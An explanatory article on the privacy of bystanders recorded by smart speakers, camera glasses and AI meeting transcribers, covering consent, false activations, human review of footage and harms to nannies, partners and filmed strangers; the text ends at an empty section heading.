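# Privacy of bystanders recorded by AI systems in shared spaces

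## Who counts as a bystander in a sensed room

Bystander privacy is the privacy of people whom a sensing system records or analyses although they do not own it, do not use it and never agreed to it. Sensing systems take in sound, images or other signals from a place. They include smart speakers, doorbell cameras, camera glasses and programs that transcribe meetings. The person who installs such a system accepts its terms, but its microphone picks up everyone within range. Companies write their privacy policies for owners, as *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) notes, and rarely explain what happens to data about other people.

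Suppose a woman attends a substance-use support group by video from the bedroom she shares with her partner. The other members' voices play through her laptop's speaker. The facilitator uses an AI tool to transcribe the session, and every participant has agreed to this. Halfway through, her partner walks in, stays out of the camera's view and says something to her.

At that moment, both the partner and the other members are exposed. The tool transcribes the partner's words, though nobody asked him and he may not know that it is running. He can also hear the other members, who are talking about their drug use and cannot see that he is there. Each exposure needs its own remedy. If the woman puts on headphones, her partner no longer hears the group, but her microphone still picks him up. Stopping the transcription keeps his words out of the record but does not prevent him from hearing the group.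 Only the partner is a bystander to the tool. The other members are participants because they agreed to the session and the transcript, although they did not agree to be overheard by someone in a member's bedroom.

### Bystanders, incidental users and surveilled subjects

Researchers disagree about who counts as a bystander. Saqib, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes*, reviewed 63 papers and set out the roles a person can have toward a device. An owner buys and installs it. A primary user controls it, often through an administrator account, while a secondary user uses it regularly with less control. An incidental user, such as a visitor, uses it now and then. A non-user never operates it but may still end up in its data. Some authors use "bystander" only for non-users, some add incidental users, and some include everyone except owners and primary users. Saqib and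 colleagues used a broad definition that covers anyone affected by a device who has no active control over its privacy settings or data collection. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a long-term study of smart homes, similarly defines a bystander as someone subject to data collection who neither owns the device nor has meaningful control over it.

On the broad view, a person can be a bystander at home. Saqib and colleagues list spouses and partners among "live-in bystanders", along with children, tenants and live-in domestic workers. In *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "incidental users" for people who come across devices that someone else owns, controls and configures. Their example is a household of a married couple, their child and an adult roommate. If the couple chose the devices together, both may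 feel they own them, but the child and the roommate, who had no say, may be incidental users in their own home. By this reasoning, the partner in the bedroom is a bystander to the transcription tool even if he paid for half the laptop.

A laptop can have bystanders just as a smart speaker can. Windl and Mayer (2022), in *The Skewed Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Environments*, applied the term "bystander" to people near someone else's phone or computer too, since these have the same sensors as smart home devices. They also observed that a bystander lacks the owner's rights to turn a device off, remove it, or review and delete its data. The partner could perhaps shut the laptop's lid, but he has no account through which to find his sentence in the transcript and erase it.

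The word "bystander" also suggests an accident. *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy* (Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2022), a design study of home cameras, therefore uses "adjacent actors" as the wider term for people near a device other than its primary user. They range from a co-user, who has some control and some benefit, to a surveilled subject, whom the owner watches on purpose and who may have little control and suffer serious harm. A pedestrian whom a camera records by mistake is a bystander in this scheme, while a delivery driver at a doorbell camera who knows that the owner may be looking is closer to an incidental user.

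One label is not enough for nannies. A nanny is a bystander when a smart speaker in the kitchen picks up her voice because she happens to be there, but she becomes a surveilled subject if the parents put up a camera to check on her work. *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 nannies, au pairs and babysitters in the United States, 22 of whom had worked in homes with indoor cameras on while they were there. *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* (Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues), based on a related set of interviews with nannies and parents, reports that most nannies were comfortable with their employers' speakers and televisions, which nobody had bought to watch them.

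A person can also change roles while the equipment, and even the recording, stays the same. Parents who bought a camera to watch the dog might open the footage to see what time the nanny arrived. Pierce and colleagues mention a camera's owner who becomes a surveilled subject when a spouse with access to the system uses it to spy. The partner in the bedroom is a bystander as long as the tool records him by accident, but he becomes a target if someone later searches the transcript to find out what he said.

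### Contextual integrity

A person's role does not settle whether a recording wrongs them. Researchers most often approach that question with contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum (2004) proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* because older theories of privacy dealt poorly with surveillance in public places. Its central claim is that privacy is kept when information flows by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, whether or not the information stays secret or under their control. For example, doctors routinely share patients' diagnoses with nurses without any loss of privacy.

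A description of an information flow must specify five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which the theory terms the "transmission principle". Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, illustrated all five with a mortgage application. The applicant signs a waiver that lets the bank obtain her credit report. She is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the contents of the report are the type of information, and the signed waiver is the condition. If the bureau sent the same report to her landlord, only the recipient would change, but the waiver would no longer justify the transfer. Nissenbaum insisted that no parameter can replace another. *Position* (2025), a paper on how AI researchers apply the theory, adds that an analysis that omits one is inconclusive.

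The two exposures in the bedroom come apart on every line.

| Parameter | The partner's words enter the transcript | The members' words reach the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The partner, through the woman's microphone | The members who speak, through her laptop's speaker |
| Recipient | The tool, the company that runs it and anyone who reads the transcript | The partner |
| Subject | The partner, and the woman if he talks about her | The other members |
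| Type of information | His voice, his words and his presence in the home of someone in a substance-use group | Drug use, relapses, names and voices |
| Condition people expect | A remark between two people at home, which nobody writes down | Confidence within the group |

The left column shows a norm of the home being broken, and the right column a norm of the group. In both, it matters a great deal who receives the information. If the woman had been on the phone to her sister, the sister would have heard the same remark, and few people would call that an invasion. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the United Kingdom, one worker said that an employer who shares camera footage with others "goes way beyond what I'm comfortable with". In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked 761 people to judge flows of bystanders' data,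 and the recipient and the purpose of sharing affected their answers most.

The theory is less decisive where there are few norms or where two sets of norms overlap. Nissenbaum conceded that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life, and that new technology creates flows nobody had imagined. Bernd and colleagues describe how norms overlap for nannies, who work in rooms that are at once a family's home, an employee's workplace and a place of care, each with its own expectations about who may watch whom. A bedroom from which someone attends a support group has much the same problem.

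For such cases Nissenbaum proposed comparing the new flow with the one it replaces, by asking who benefits, who is harmed, whether that division is fair, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. The transcript may help the facilitator, and perhaps the woman, but the partner gets nothing from it and his words are left on record. Nissenbaum used medicine to show how a flow can undermine a setting's purposes. If lax access to records leads people to avoid diagnosis and treatment, other people suffer too, and health care serves its purpose less well. A support group is probably at least as fragile, since it depends on members saying things they would not say in front of a stranger. This concern counts more against the partner overhearing the group than against the tool transcribing his sentence.

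### Why one person's consent cannot cover another

The woman's agreement to the transcription covers what the tool does with her own words, but not her partner's. Similarly, the mortgage applicant's waiver works because the report is about her, and it would not release her husband's credit history. United States federal law on recording conversations is more permissive and requires the consent of only one party. Frik and colleagues classify the bystander's situation as "interdependent privacy" because what happens to his data depends on the owner's choices about installing and configuring the device, often made without his knowledge.

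No one offered the partner any choice about being recorded when he walked into his own bedroom. His living there, and perhaps knowing about the weekly session, could be taken as consent. Saqib and colleagues describe this inference in shared homes and in domestic work, where an employer may treat a nanny's staying in the job after learning of a camera as agreement to it. They counter that consent must be explicit and freely given. Bystanders, unlike owners, never get to accept or refuse a device's privacy policy, and awkwardness can keep a guest from objecting or from taking back an earlier yes.

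*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) presents an assistant that listens continuously to conversations on behalf of one wearer and builds a lasting profile from them. The other speakers have not consented and cannot see or query that profile, and the assistant's false alarms interrupt them too. Its developers tested the system on the ICSI corpus of recorded meetings, and acknowledged that the people in those meetings had consented to research on meetings, not to a study in which their remarks would trigger somebody else's assistant. If a person's consent to one use does not easily cover another, there is little reason to treat the wearer's consent as covering the other speakers.

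A flow without consent is not always a violation. Members of a support group talk about partners, parents and employers who never agreed to it, and the group could hardly work otherwise. Contextual integrity can accommodate this because consent is only one of many conditions of transfer. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) also lists "reciprocally", "with authorization" and "with notice", and Nissenbaum's list includes "in confidence", which normally governs what members say about people at home. *Position* criticises work that reduces the theory to enforcing consent. The missing consent is a good reason to look closely at the partner's case, but the stronger complaint is about the whole flow, in which a private remark went in writing to a company's software with no notice to the man who made it.

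### What research on single-user assistants has covered

Many AI assistants are designed for a single user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call this the single-user assumption. In assistants built on large language models, the standard conversation format has one role for human input, labelled "user". Memory, preferences and permissions are usually tied to that person too. If someone else speaks nearby, the assistant may mistake their words for the user's. A transcription tool that made this mistake would attribute the partner's sentence to the woman in a record about her substance use.

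Chen and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without pooling the results. They searched five research databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and retrieved 4,086 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 3,470 titles and abstracts, then assessed 237 papers in full. To be included, a paper had to concern an assistant organised around one user, show another person becoming involved in its operation, and give a traceable account of a resulting risk. Forty-eight papers met these criteria, and citation tracing and a supplementary search added ten, bringing the total to 58.

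From these the reviewers extracted 118 "risk instances", each the smallest traceable case in which an assistant meant for one user involved someone else and a risk followed. They then classified how the other people had become involved, which gave 123 assignments because some instances had more than one such actor. In 100 of them the other person dealt with the assistant directly, for example by sharing an account or receiving a message it had written. In 8 the person appeared only in the user's emails, files or other data. The remaining 15 (12%) were classified as sensing, the category that fits the partner in the bedroom. Even this category is broader than bystanders to a recording, because it includes people who were merely exposed to what an assistant said or did.

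The small share reflects where researchers have looked more than how often microphones record bystanders. Chen and colleagues warn that their counts do not estimate how common or severe a risk is in real use. Their criteria also excluded devices that do not rely on a language model, which are the subject of much of the older work on home cameras and smart speakers.

They also recorded what, if anything, each study offered against the risk it described.

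| Response to the risk | Instances (of 118) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented in the study | 32 | 27% |
| Only proposed | 70 | 59% |
| None recorded | 16 | 14% |

"Implemented" means that researchers built or tested something, which is far from a safeguard in a product people can buy. The figures cover bystander privacy along with every other risk that arises when several people encounter an assistant built for one user, such as housemates reading each other's prompts, agents obeying the wrong manager and travel planners ignoring half the group. The largest category, with 52 instances, concerns information that passes from one person to another, and it also extends beyond bystanders to shared accounts and office systems. Sixteen of those 52 rest on argument rather than the study's own data, compared with 8 of the other 66, so the evidence on privacy is somewhat more speculative than the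 rest.

Chen and colleagues found some working mechanisms for people picked up by microphones and cameras, including filters that drop incidental speakers and a headset system that crops video frames before uploading them. The same literature also included proposals to ask for consent in the moment, show visible signs that a system is recording, and give bystanders a way to opt out.

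## How devices come to record people who never agreed

A recording of a bystander can pass through eight steps. A sensor picks up sound or light, and the device holds the latest moments in a short-term memory called a buffer. Something then triggers the device to keep what it picks up, and it uploads the recording to a company's server. Software there transcribes the speech or analyses the images. The company stores the output, may show some of it to human reviewers and may train its models on it.

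A bystander has the best chance of noticing or stopping the recording in the first few steps.

| Step | What a bystander could know | What a bystander could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and buffer | That a device is in the room, if they spot it | Leave, stay silent, cover a lens or unplug the device |
| Trigger | That a light has come on, if they can see it | Tell the device to stop, or ask the owner to |
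| Upload | Nothing beyond the light | Cut the power or the internet connection |
| Transcription or image analysis | Nothing | Nothing |
| Storage | Whatever the owner chooses to show them | Ask the owner to delete the recording |
| Human review | That the company uses reviewers, if its terms mention them | Nothing directly |
| Training | That the company trains on recordings, if its terms mention it | Nothing directly |

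Even owners have little control over the later steps. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that transfer, storage and processing usually take place on systems that users cannot reach, and therefore concentrates on controls at the sensor. Those controls have limits too. Sound passes through a closed door, and many owners distrust a smart speaker's mute button even when it does cut off the microphone, so some unplug the speaker instead. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia who unplugged their speakers, muted them or avoided talking to them. Owners are free to do this, but a guest who unplugs the host's speaker will probably have to explain why.

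### From wake word to server

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) traced the early processing steps inside a first-generation Amazon Echo by gaining full access to the speaker and decrypting its traffic. Their findings describe the software of 2019 and 2020, but they show how a wake-word device works.

A small program on the Echo compared all incoming sound with the wake word and scored the match from 0 to 1. The speaker kept its light off and sent nothing until a score exceeded 0.57, when it turned on the light and began streaming sound to Amazon. The stream included about half a second of sound from before the wake word, which the speaker had been holding in its buffer.

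Amazon's servers then ran a second, more powerful check. If they found no wake word, they signaled the device to stop, but it had already uploaded one or two seconds of speech. If the second check made the same mistake as the first, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

The Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on, and network traffic suggested the same for the other assistants except a Xiaomi speaker. That speaker seemed to upload uncertain cases for a second check without lighting up, so a bystander watching it would have had no warning.

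### Four kinds of capture

A wake-word device is meant to record only commands. It can also record bystanders if they talk while someone else gives a command, or after a false activation, when the device mistakes another sound for its wake word. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which applies to its camera glasses, the "voice interactions" that the company processes include accidental activations and any background sound.

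Always-listening wearables pick up sound without a wake word. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that Meta was testing a "super-sensing" prototype. According to The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story, the glasses could take a photo every few seconds and sample sound throughout the wearer's day. Anyone who spent the day with the wearer would appear in that data many times. They could avoid this only by staying away or persuading the wearer to take the glasses off.

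A meeting transcriber runs from the moment someone switches it on until someone switches it off, and it takes in everything in between. In a video call, it picks up sound from every participant's room, though the person who started it can see only a small part of each. If a participant calls from her bedroom and her partner walks in off camera and speaks, the tool transcribes his words as intended. Better wake-word detection would not help him, because a person had already switched the tool on. A notice on the laptop's screen would not help much either, because he may not be able to see it.

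Cameras vary more in what triggers them to record. A home camera may record continuously or only when something moves in front of it. Camera glasses record when the wearer presses a button or gives a command, but an AI assistant can also take a picture to answer a question. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that in early 2024 the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the question, but that since late 2024 the assistant has inferred from the question whether it needs a picture, so "what kind of plant is this?" is enough. This is more convenient, but it also makes a false detection of "Hey Meta" much more likely to result in a photo of whoever is in front of the glasses. In the United States and Canada, a feature for continuous conversation can also capture video clips.

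### How a threshold trades missed commands against false activations

No wake-word threshold prevents both missed commands and accidental recordings. Lowering the threshold makes the device miss fewer commands, especially quiet or unclear ones, but record more speech that nobody addressed to it. The Echo's threshold dropped from 0.57 to 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call. A word that scored 0.5, perhaps "commuter" for the wake word "Computer", would have started an upload during a song but not in a quiet room.

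A missed command annoys the owner, who can repeat it, while a false activation exposes everyone within range to recording. Engineers do not always account for this exposure. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that leaves the microphone open and decides whether each stretch of speech is meant for the device. The paper suggests setting the program's threshold by weighing missed requests against wrongly forwarded speech, but the harm it counts from wrongly forwarded speech is wasted computing.

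Two laboratory studies from 2020 measured false activations by playing hours of television to smart speakers. Their results for particular products are now out of date. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 shows to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in the United Kingdom. They observed up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. Most were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough for about 22 words at the shows' average pace of 131 words a minute.

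Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers with 13 days of English-language audio, playing each sample twice. Microsoft's Cortana produced 198 false activations, Amazon's "Alexa" 100 and Apple's "Hey Siri" 9. Typical mistakes were "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A second check on the companies' servers missed about half of the mistakes overall but caught nearly all of Cortana's.

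The studies disagree about Apple's speaker, which was among the best in one and close to the worst in the other, with 51 false activations. Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted. Dubois and colleagues counted every activation for which the subtitles did not contain the exact wake word, so "Siri" without "Hey" counted as a mistake. Schönherr and colleagues excluded words similar to the wake word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa", and kept only activations that they could reproduce. This may also explain why they found that about three quarters of the Amazon and Google mistakes were fairly repeatable, while Dubois and colleagues saw most mistakes in under a quarter of their runs. If the same sentence sets off a speaker one day and not the next, bystanders cannot avoid being recorded by watching what they say.

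More recent work offers few comparable figures. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), a paper on wake-word detection, sets the detection threshold to miss as few wake words as possible while allowing at most one false alarm per two hours of speech. Within that design limit, a device that hears six hours of speech a day could activate by mistake three times. Kim and colleagues tested their open-microphone program on 60 hours of recordings with several speakers. When the program used sound alone, 11% of the speech it passed on was not meant for the device, and it missed 17% of the speech that was. Adding a camera cut these errors to 3% and 7%, but meant that the device also captured images of the people in the room. The recordings came from the researchers' own company and deliberately included many ambiguous remarks.

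Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, give the clearest recent picture of the trade-off. The Samsung researchers used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had marked as unintended. The proportion in this test set doesn't indicate how often smart speakers activate by mistake at home. After transcription, a language model judged whether each activation was intended and blocked the assistant's response if it was confident enough that it wasn't. A second version also had a memory of past mistakes, inferred from reactions such as a user saying "stop".

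| Confidence needed to block | False activations blocked, model alone | Clear commands wrongly blocked, model alone | False activations blocked, with memory | Clear commands wrongly blocked, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55% | 6% | 43% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The test included only 100 clear commands, meaning recordings without noise or other problems. Many more genuine commands had such problems, and at the lowest setting the model alone wrongly blocked 21% of them, compared with 7% for the version with memory. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the memory because the test included interactions it had learned from. Even so, at every setting a large share of false activations got through. When the model does block a recording, the assistant has already turned the bystander's speech into text.

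### What changes when a language model processes the recording

Voice assistants transcribed commands long before they used large language models, but software can now do much more with remarks that were not commands. Suppose a user's partner says in the bedroom, "There's still beer in the fridge from Saturday." Anyone with a transcript can find that remark in a second by searching for "beer", instead of listening for it in an hour of audio.

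The transcription tool also has to assign the sentence to someone. The usual technique, speaker diarization, divides a recording by who is talking but, as Kim and colleagues note, does not show whom they are talking to. Both voices in the bedroom come through one laptop, so a tool that labels speech by account will make the remark about beer look like the woman's own admission, the kind of mix-up Chen and colleagues warned of. A tool could check for a second voice with speaker verification, which tests whether speech comes from one enrolled person.

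A transcript can hide accidental activations and misheard words. Saraswat and colleagues describe a television phrase that activates an assistant and is transcribed as a clean, complete sentence, with nothing in the text to show that nobody was speaking to the device. Speech recognition can also replace unclear words with a similar-sounding phrase that makes sense. Their system therefore compares transcripts of the same audio from two different models and treats disagreement as a warning. Neither a program that receives only one transcript nor a facilitator who reads it a week later can make this comparison.

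A summary is even further removed from what was said. It might contain "has alcohol at home" without the original sentence or any hint that someone else was speaking. If the tool keeps a memory between sessions, it might bring the point up again next month. Deleting the audio would not necessarily delete the summary or the memory. Meta's always-listening prototype raises the same problem. The company says it will not store the raw footage, but The News International notes that data extracted from the footage could still be used in AI training. A promise to delete recordings protects bystanders much less if the company keeps the data extracted from those recordings.

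### Human reviewers

Companies pay people to check recordings partly because software often fails to detect its own errors. Meta says in its notice that trained reviewers are particularly helpful with voice interactions that machines are likely to misinterpret. Background voices and accidental activations are hard for machines to interpret, so reviewers may well hear a disproportionate number of bystanders.

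The practice first caused a public outcry in 2019. According to UploadVR, Bloomberg reported that subcontractors had heard intimate bedside conversations recorded by Amazon Echo devices, and The Guardian reported the same about Apple's Siri. Many companies then paused their review programmes, according to Schönherr and colleagues.

In late February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation into footage from Meta's glasses. They had spoken to workers in Nairobi at Sama, an outsourcing company that prepared training data for Meta. According to The Decoder, the workers labelled objects in images and videos so that Meta's AI systems could learn to recognise them. "We see everything — from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). Several said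 they had seen people undressing, using the toilet or having sex, and others said they had seen bank cards.

A Learning Day's *The cost of the smarts behind smart glasses* (2026) quotes a worker's account from the Swedish investigation. In it, a man puts his glasses on the bedside table and leaves the room, and soon afterwards his wife comes in and changes her clothes. She is not wearing the glasses, and her husband is not there to notice that they are recording.

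UploadVR reports that such footage comes from the assistant's picture-taking feature and accidental activations, and that ordinary photos and videos do not go to reviewers. Meta replied that it filters the images before review, including by blurring faces and licence plates, and that a light on the glasses shows when they are recording. The workers said the filter sometimes failed and left other intimate details visible.

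News reports differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune (2026) says the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, but The Decoder reports that users could not turn the processing off. Meta has said that it disclosed possible human review in its terms of service, according to The Next Web's *Seven million cameras on seven million faces* (2026). Whichever account is right, the wife had no choice. The evidence for what reviewers saw is testimony from several workers to journalists. It is good evidence that such footage reached reviewers, but it doesn't show how often.

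Meta ended its contract with Sama in April 2026, saying Sama did not meet its standards, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice. Data-protection authorities in the United Kingdom and Kenya opened investigations, and a lawsuit in the United States now includes claims on behalf of bystanders, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down. After the contract ended, contractors could still see some of the images that users sent to Meta AI, according to an investigation The Guardian published in August, cited in Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026).

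### Retention and training settings

The makers' settings belong to the owner's account. The storage periods below for Amazon, Apple and Google are those Schönherr and colleagues found in 2020, and they may have changed since. UploadVR describes the review settings at Apple, Google and Meta. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025), a review of 171 papers, describes Amazon's. Meta's storage periods come from its notice, in effect since July 2025.

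| Company | How long it keeps voice recordings | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 or 18 months, as the owner chooses (2020) | On unless the owner opts out |
| Apple | Up to 24 months (2020) | Off unless the owner opts in |
| Google | 3 or 18 months, as the owner chooses (2020) | On for Gemini unless the owner opts out |
| Meta's AI glasses | Up to a year, or 90 days after the company detects a false activation | On, with no opt-out |

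In April 2025, Meta removed the setting that let owners of its Ray-Ban glasses turn off the storage of voice recordings. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reported that owners would have to delete recordings by hand instead, and that Meta had also switched on the assistant's use of the camera by default.

Under the current notice, Meta keeps recordings even when the wearer activated the glasses by accident. The 90-day limit applies only if Meta's systems detect the mistake. Otherwise, Meta can keep the recording for a year, like any other. Samsung's results suggest that a detector may miss many such mistakes, though Meta's detector could be better or worse.

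Meta also changes the pitch of recordings before reviewers hear them, which makes a voice harder to recognise but does not hide a name or address that someone says aloud. According to a version of the notice for India, Meta uses outside vendors as well as its own employees to review recordings.

A Meta spokesperson said that photos taken with its smart glasses stay on the wearer's phone and do not automatically go into AI training unless the wearer shares them with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in March 2026 that a setting called "Cloud media", which sends photos and videos to Meta's servers for processing and temporary storage, was on by default, as virtual.reality.news reports. A picture of a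 bystander can therefore leave the phone without the wearer deciding to share it, even if no reviewer ever sees it.

Wearers can limit this by turning off "Cloud media" and the "Hey Meta" wake word, according to Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses*. The glasses then stop reacting to phrases that sound like the wake word, and wearers can still call up the assistant with the touchpad. Bystanders have no way to check whether a wearer has changed these settings.

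At the last step, a bystander's best hope is that the wearer finds the recording and deletes it. In its notice, Meta promises to stop using deleted recordings to improve its products, but it does not promise to retrain models already trained on them. European Union member states back changes to data-protection law that could make it easier to train AI on recordings from smart glasses, according to Soares (2026) in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

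## What being recorded does to bystanders

A recording can harm a bystander without anyone playing it back. A nanny who thinks a camera might be on will put off a private phone call, even if her employer never opens the feed. Other harms begin only when the recording reaches a particular audience, such as an employer, a partner or several thousand strangers.

### Exposure of health and intimate facts

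People do and say things at home that they would hide elsewhere, and a device in the room records those things too. One man's camera glasses recorded his wife changing her clothes in her own bedroom, where she had no reason to be careful.

Facts about someone's health often emerge when details are combined. The partner's remark about beer is not medical information, but in the transcript of a substance-use group it can suggest a relapse. It also hints at his own drinking habits.

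*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, warns that AI recognition could make such exposure immediate. Someone once had to go through footage afterwards to work out who a stranger was or what condition they had, but software could infer a person's health status or affiliations while the wearer is still looking at them. The paper is predicting a risk here, whereas workers say they saw the bedroom footage.

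### Public humiliation

Men wearing smart glasses have approached women and posted the encounters on TikTok and Instagram, Stazicker (2026) reported for the BBC in *Women filmed in secret for social media content*. One woman, identified as Alice, thought she was having a normal conversation with a man wearing such glasses in a London shopping centre. The footage drew about 40,000 views, according to Digital Trends' *The privacy nightmare of smart glasses turns real*. Bitdefender reports that legal experts who spoke to the BBC were concerned about a request for payment to remove the footage. Another woman, Zanjani, told The Independent that being secretly filmed and posted online was "very anxiety-provoking". She thought the man was deliberately looking for women who were drunk or vulnerable.

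Smart glasses make it easier to film people without their knowledge. A privacy activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Fortune (2026) that people can usually tell when someone is holding up a phone to film them. A woman who sees a phone can walk off or object, but if she sees only a man in glasses, she may keep talking while he records her answers to use as material.

Publishing the videos then lets strangers join in the harassment. Hong (2026) reported in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* that researchers at the University of Sydney analysed more than 350 videos by self-described "pick-up artists" and classified the behaviour in 60% of them as potentially harassing. Women faced derogatory commentary in 43%. The researchers also found a link between how covert the recording device appeared and how severe the harassment was. According to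 404 Media, viewers often blamed the women, calling them rude or dismissive for rejecting the men. The genre depends on such encounters, so these percentages do not describe what most owners of camera glasses film.

### Control by an employer or partner

One of the 25 nannies Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed lost her job over camera footage. Her employers told her they had seen her use her phone for about ten minutes while the child played on the floor. She believed the footage was an excuse for religious discrimination. Another nanny left a family who constantly checked the cameras and texted her about what she was doing wrong.

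In both homes, the parents could watch whenever they liked and decide which parts of the footage mattered. Nannies rarely knew how often anyone was watching, and most could not view the recordings themselves. One came back from leave to find a new camera and wondered whether her employers were checking on her more because she had taken time off. Nannies who objected to being recorded also risked losing work, since most of the 16 parents in the study said they would not be inclined to hire a nanny who did.

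Cameras can also protect the person they record. Several nannies thought footage could clear them if a child got hurt, and one felt more relaxed in a home without cameras but safer in one with them. This protection is weaker if only the employer can retrieve the footage.

Partners and relatives can use the same equipment in much the same way. Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *My Best Friend’s Husband Sees and Knows Everything*, surveyed 1,459 people in Germany, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. One respondent said that a partner had put several cameras around their apartment "basically to monitor my activity". Another had objected to a father's security devices. He switched them off when the family was at home, but he still controlled them from his own device, and the respondent could not tell whether they were on.

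Among people who used a device at least as much as anyone else in their household, 96% of men had helped choose its privacy settings, compared with 78% of women. Men therefore more often have the means to control others through the settings, though these figures don't show that they do so. A violent partner could use the settings to do far more damage.

### Self-censorship

Visitors cannot easily turn off someone else's smart speaker, so they watch what they say. Despres and colleagues heard from 115 people who took precautions around a speaker in someone else's home, and 36% of the precautions they named were changes in how they spoke. In people's own homes the figure was 11%, and the most common precaution was turning the speaker off. Around other people's security cameras, visitors kept out of view, behaved differently or covered themselves.

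Nannies described something similar over whole working days. One found it harder to be silly with the children because she was thinking about being watched. Others left the camera's view to eat or take a break. Several wanted to know whether a camera recorded sound so they could avoid private phone calls in front of it. One preferred not to know, because knowing would make her self-conscious.

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* describes a "panoptic effect" among domestic workers in the United Kingdom. The term comes from the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always is. A broken camera would have the same effect on a nanny who thinks it works.

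Some parents saw this as a benefit, thinking that nannies would correct their behaviour if they knew a camera might be on. A few nannies agreed that cameras helped them control their emotions. But the parents mostly overlooked the strain of being on camera all day, and assumed that a nanny would want to be out of view only to do something private or wrong. In the bedroom, a partner who knows about the transcription tool can stay silent or stay out, but either way he loses the ordinary use of his own room for an hour a week.

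### Identification by face or voice

A video of a stranger does less harm if nobody can find out who she is. The Sydney researchers found that some people in the videos they studied had been identified or doxxed (had their personal details published). Viewers can identify someone without special software if they recognise a face, a street or a work uniform. Face recognition would let them identify a person none of them knows. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Hong that the combination of glasses, facial recognition and AI had created conditions "that we just aren't prepared to deal with yet".

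Voices can also identify people, but in a home, others may not need a voiceprint to recognize someone. The partner's sentence appears in a transcript of the woman's session, so anyone who reads it and knows her can guess which man was in her bedroom.

When Frik and colleagues asked survey participants what controls bystanders should have, only 1% suggested hiding identities, for example by blurring faces or changing voices. The scenarios involved speakers, door locks and fixed cameras, which may be less likely than smart glasses to make people think about strangers recognizing them.

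### Loss of any means to correct or delete

Few bystanders have the account they would need to view or delete a recording. Despres and colleagues found that 72% of people who used a particular device in someone else's home had no account or profile on it, and only 9% had their own. Most of the nannies studied had no access to the cameras' settings, and the parents were unwilling to let them edit or delete footage. Many nannies agreed that such access would cause problems. Some suggested that footage should expire automatically instead, so that nobody would have to ask for it to be deleted.

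Manufacturers leave bystanders' privacy up to the device's owner. In *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes*, Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues (2022) checked the features and privacy policies of 17 devices. They found no mention of bystanders' privacy for 15 of them. The other two came only with advice that owners should be considerate. Help Net Security's *Connected homes* reports that researchers in Budapest later reviewed the policies of 20 makers of cameras and smart doorbells and found that most still left this responsibility to the owner.

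People cannot correct what others conclude from a recording they cannot see. The nanny who lost her job was faulted for ten minutes of phone use, and without the rest of the day's footage she could not show how she had spent the day. If the transcription tool attributes the partner's remark about beer to the woman, she might notice the mistake when she reads the transcript, but he will probably never see the transcript.

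A recording is even harder to delete once it is public. TikTok banned the account that posted the video of Alice, and Meta removed reposts from its platforms. But the BBC identified several other accounts on YouTube, Instagram and Threads that the same man allegedly ran.

### How little of this anyone has measured

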